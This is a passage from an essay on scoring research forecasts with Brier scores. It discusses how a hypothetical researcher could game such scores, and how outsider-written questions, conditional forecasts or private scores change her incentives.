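However, the requirement doesn't make the exploratory project more attractive. Julia still expects a score of 0.0475 if she does only incremental experiments and 0.21 if she does only exploratory ones. The requirement may even increase the pressure on her choice of work, because once she can't leave an uncertain experiment out of her record, she can protect her average only by not running it. Some surgeons similarly protected their averages by turning patients away.

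She could also dilute the uncertain experiments. If she runs ten routine checks for every exploratory experiment, her expected average is

(10 × 0.0475 + 0.21) / 11 = 0.06,

almost as good as if she did no exploratory work at all. Weighting each forecast by the effort behind it would help. If the exploratory experiment takes ten times as much work as each check, the weighted average is 0.13. But the laboratory would then have to measure effort, and Julia would still do best by giving up exploratory work altogether.

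### Questions written by outsiders

Outsiders could write the questions about Julia's project, as IARPA did for the Good Judgment Project. If they ask only whether each project will work, the incremental one keeps its full advantage. They could avoid this by setting a threshold for each project that it has an even chance of meeting. For the incremental project, they might ask whether the monitor will catch at least 91% of the cheating, if experts think it is equally likely to land above or below that figure. Julia would then expect a Brier score of 0.25 on both projects unless she knew more than the experts.

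The question writers would need to understand every project well enough to find such a threshold, which is hardest for the most original projects. Julia would score best on projects where the writers misjudged the threshold badly. If they set it at 91% and she knows that the monitor almost always catches 98%, she can get a nearly perfect score from a routine check.

Another possibility is to have someone other than the forecaster choose the project. Boeken and colleagues define scoring rules for conditional forecasts. The forecaster predicts what will happen under each available action, and the score depends on the forecast, the action taken and the outcome. Julia could forecast both projects, and a manager could decide which one she does. She couldn't choose the easier project herself, but she could exaggerate its chances to influence the manager. The arrangement would also take away from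 her the decision her taste was supposed to inform.

### Keeping the scores private

If only Julia sees her scores, the incremental project still has a better expected Brier score, but choosing it brings her no reward. She can record a 30% chance for the exploratory project and use the result to improve her judgment. This is the purpose of Olah's exercises, and it was also the main purpose of Open Philanthropy's dashboards.

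The funder's experience suggests that people can make uncertain predictions under such a system. An honest forecaster who knew the true probabilities would expect an average Brier score of 0.217 if every event had about a 32% or 68% chance, so the staff were clearly not seeking out sure things. But the dashboards in 2022 showed calibration and not Brier scores, which the organisation hoped to add later. Uncertain events don't make calibration worse, so these dashboards gave the staff no reason to avoid them. Showing Brier scores could change that even without a reward, as it did for the forecaster who became reluctant to answer uncertain questions on Fatebook.

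Private feedback also does little to help funders decide whose taste to trust. Researchers could show their records when applying for a grant or a job, but those with good scores would be the most likely to. Funders would soon wonder whether anyone who didn't had poor scores, so the scores would affect careers after all.
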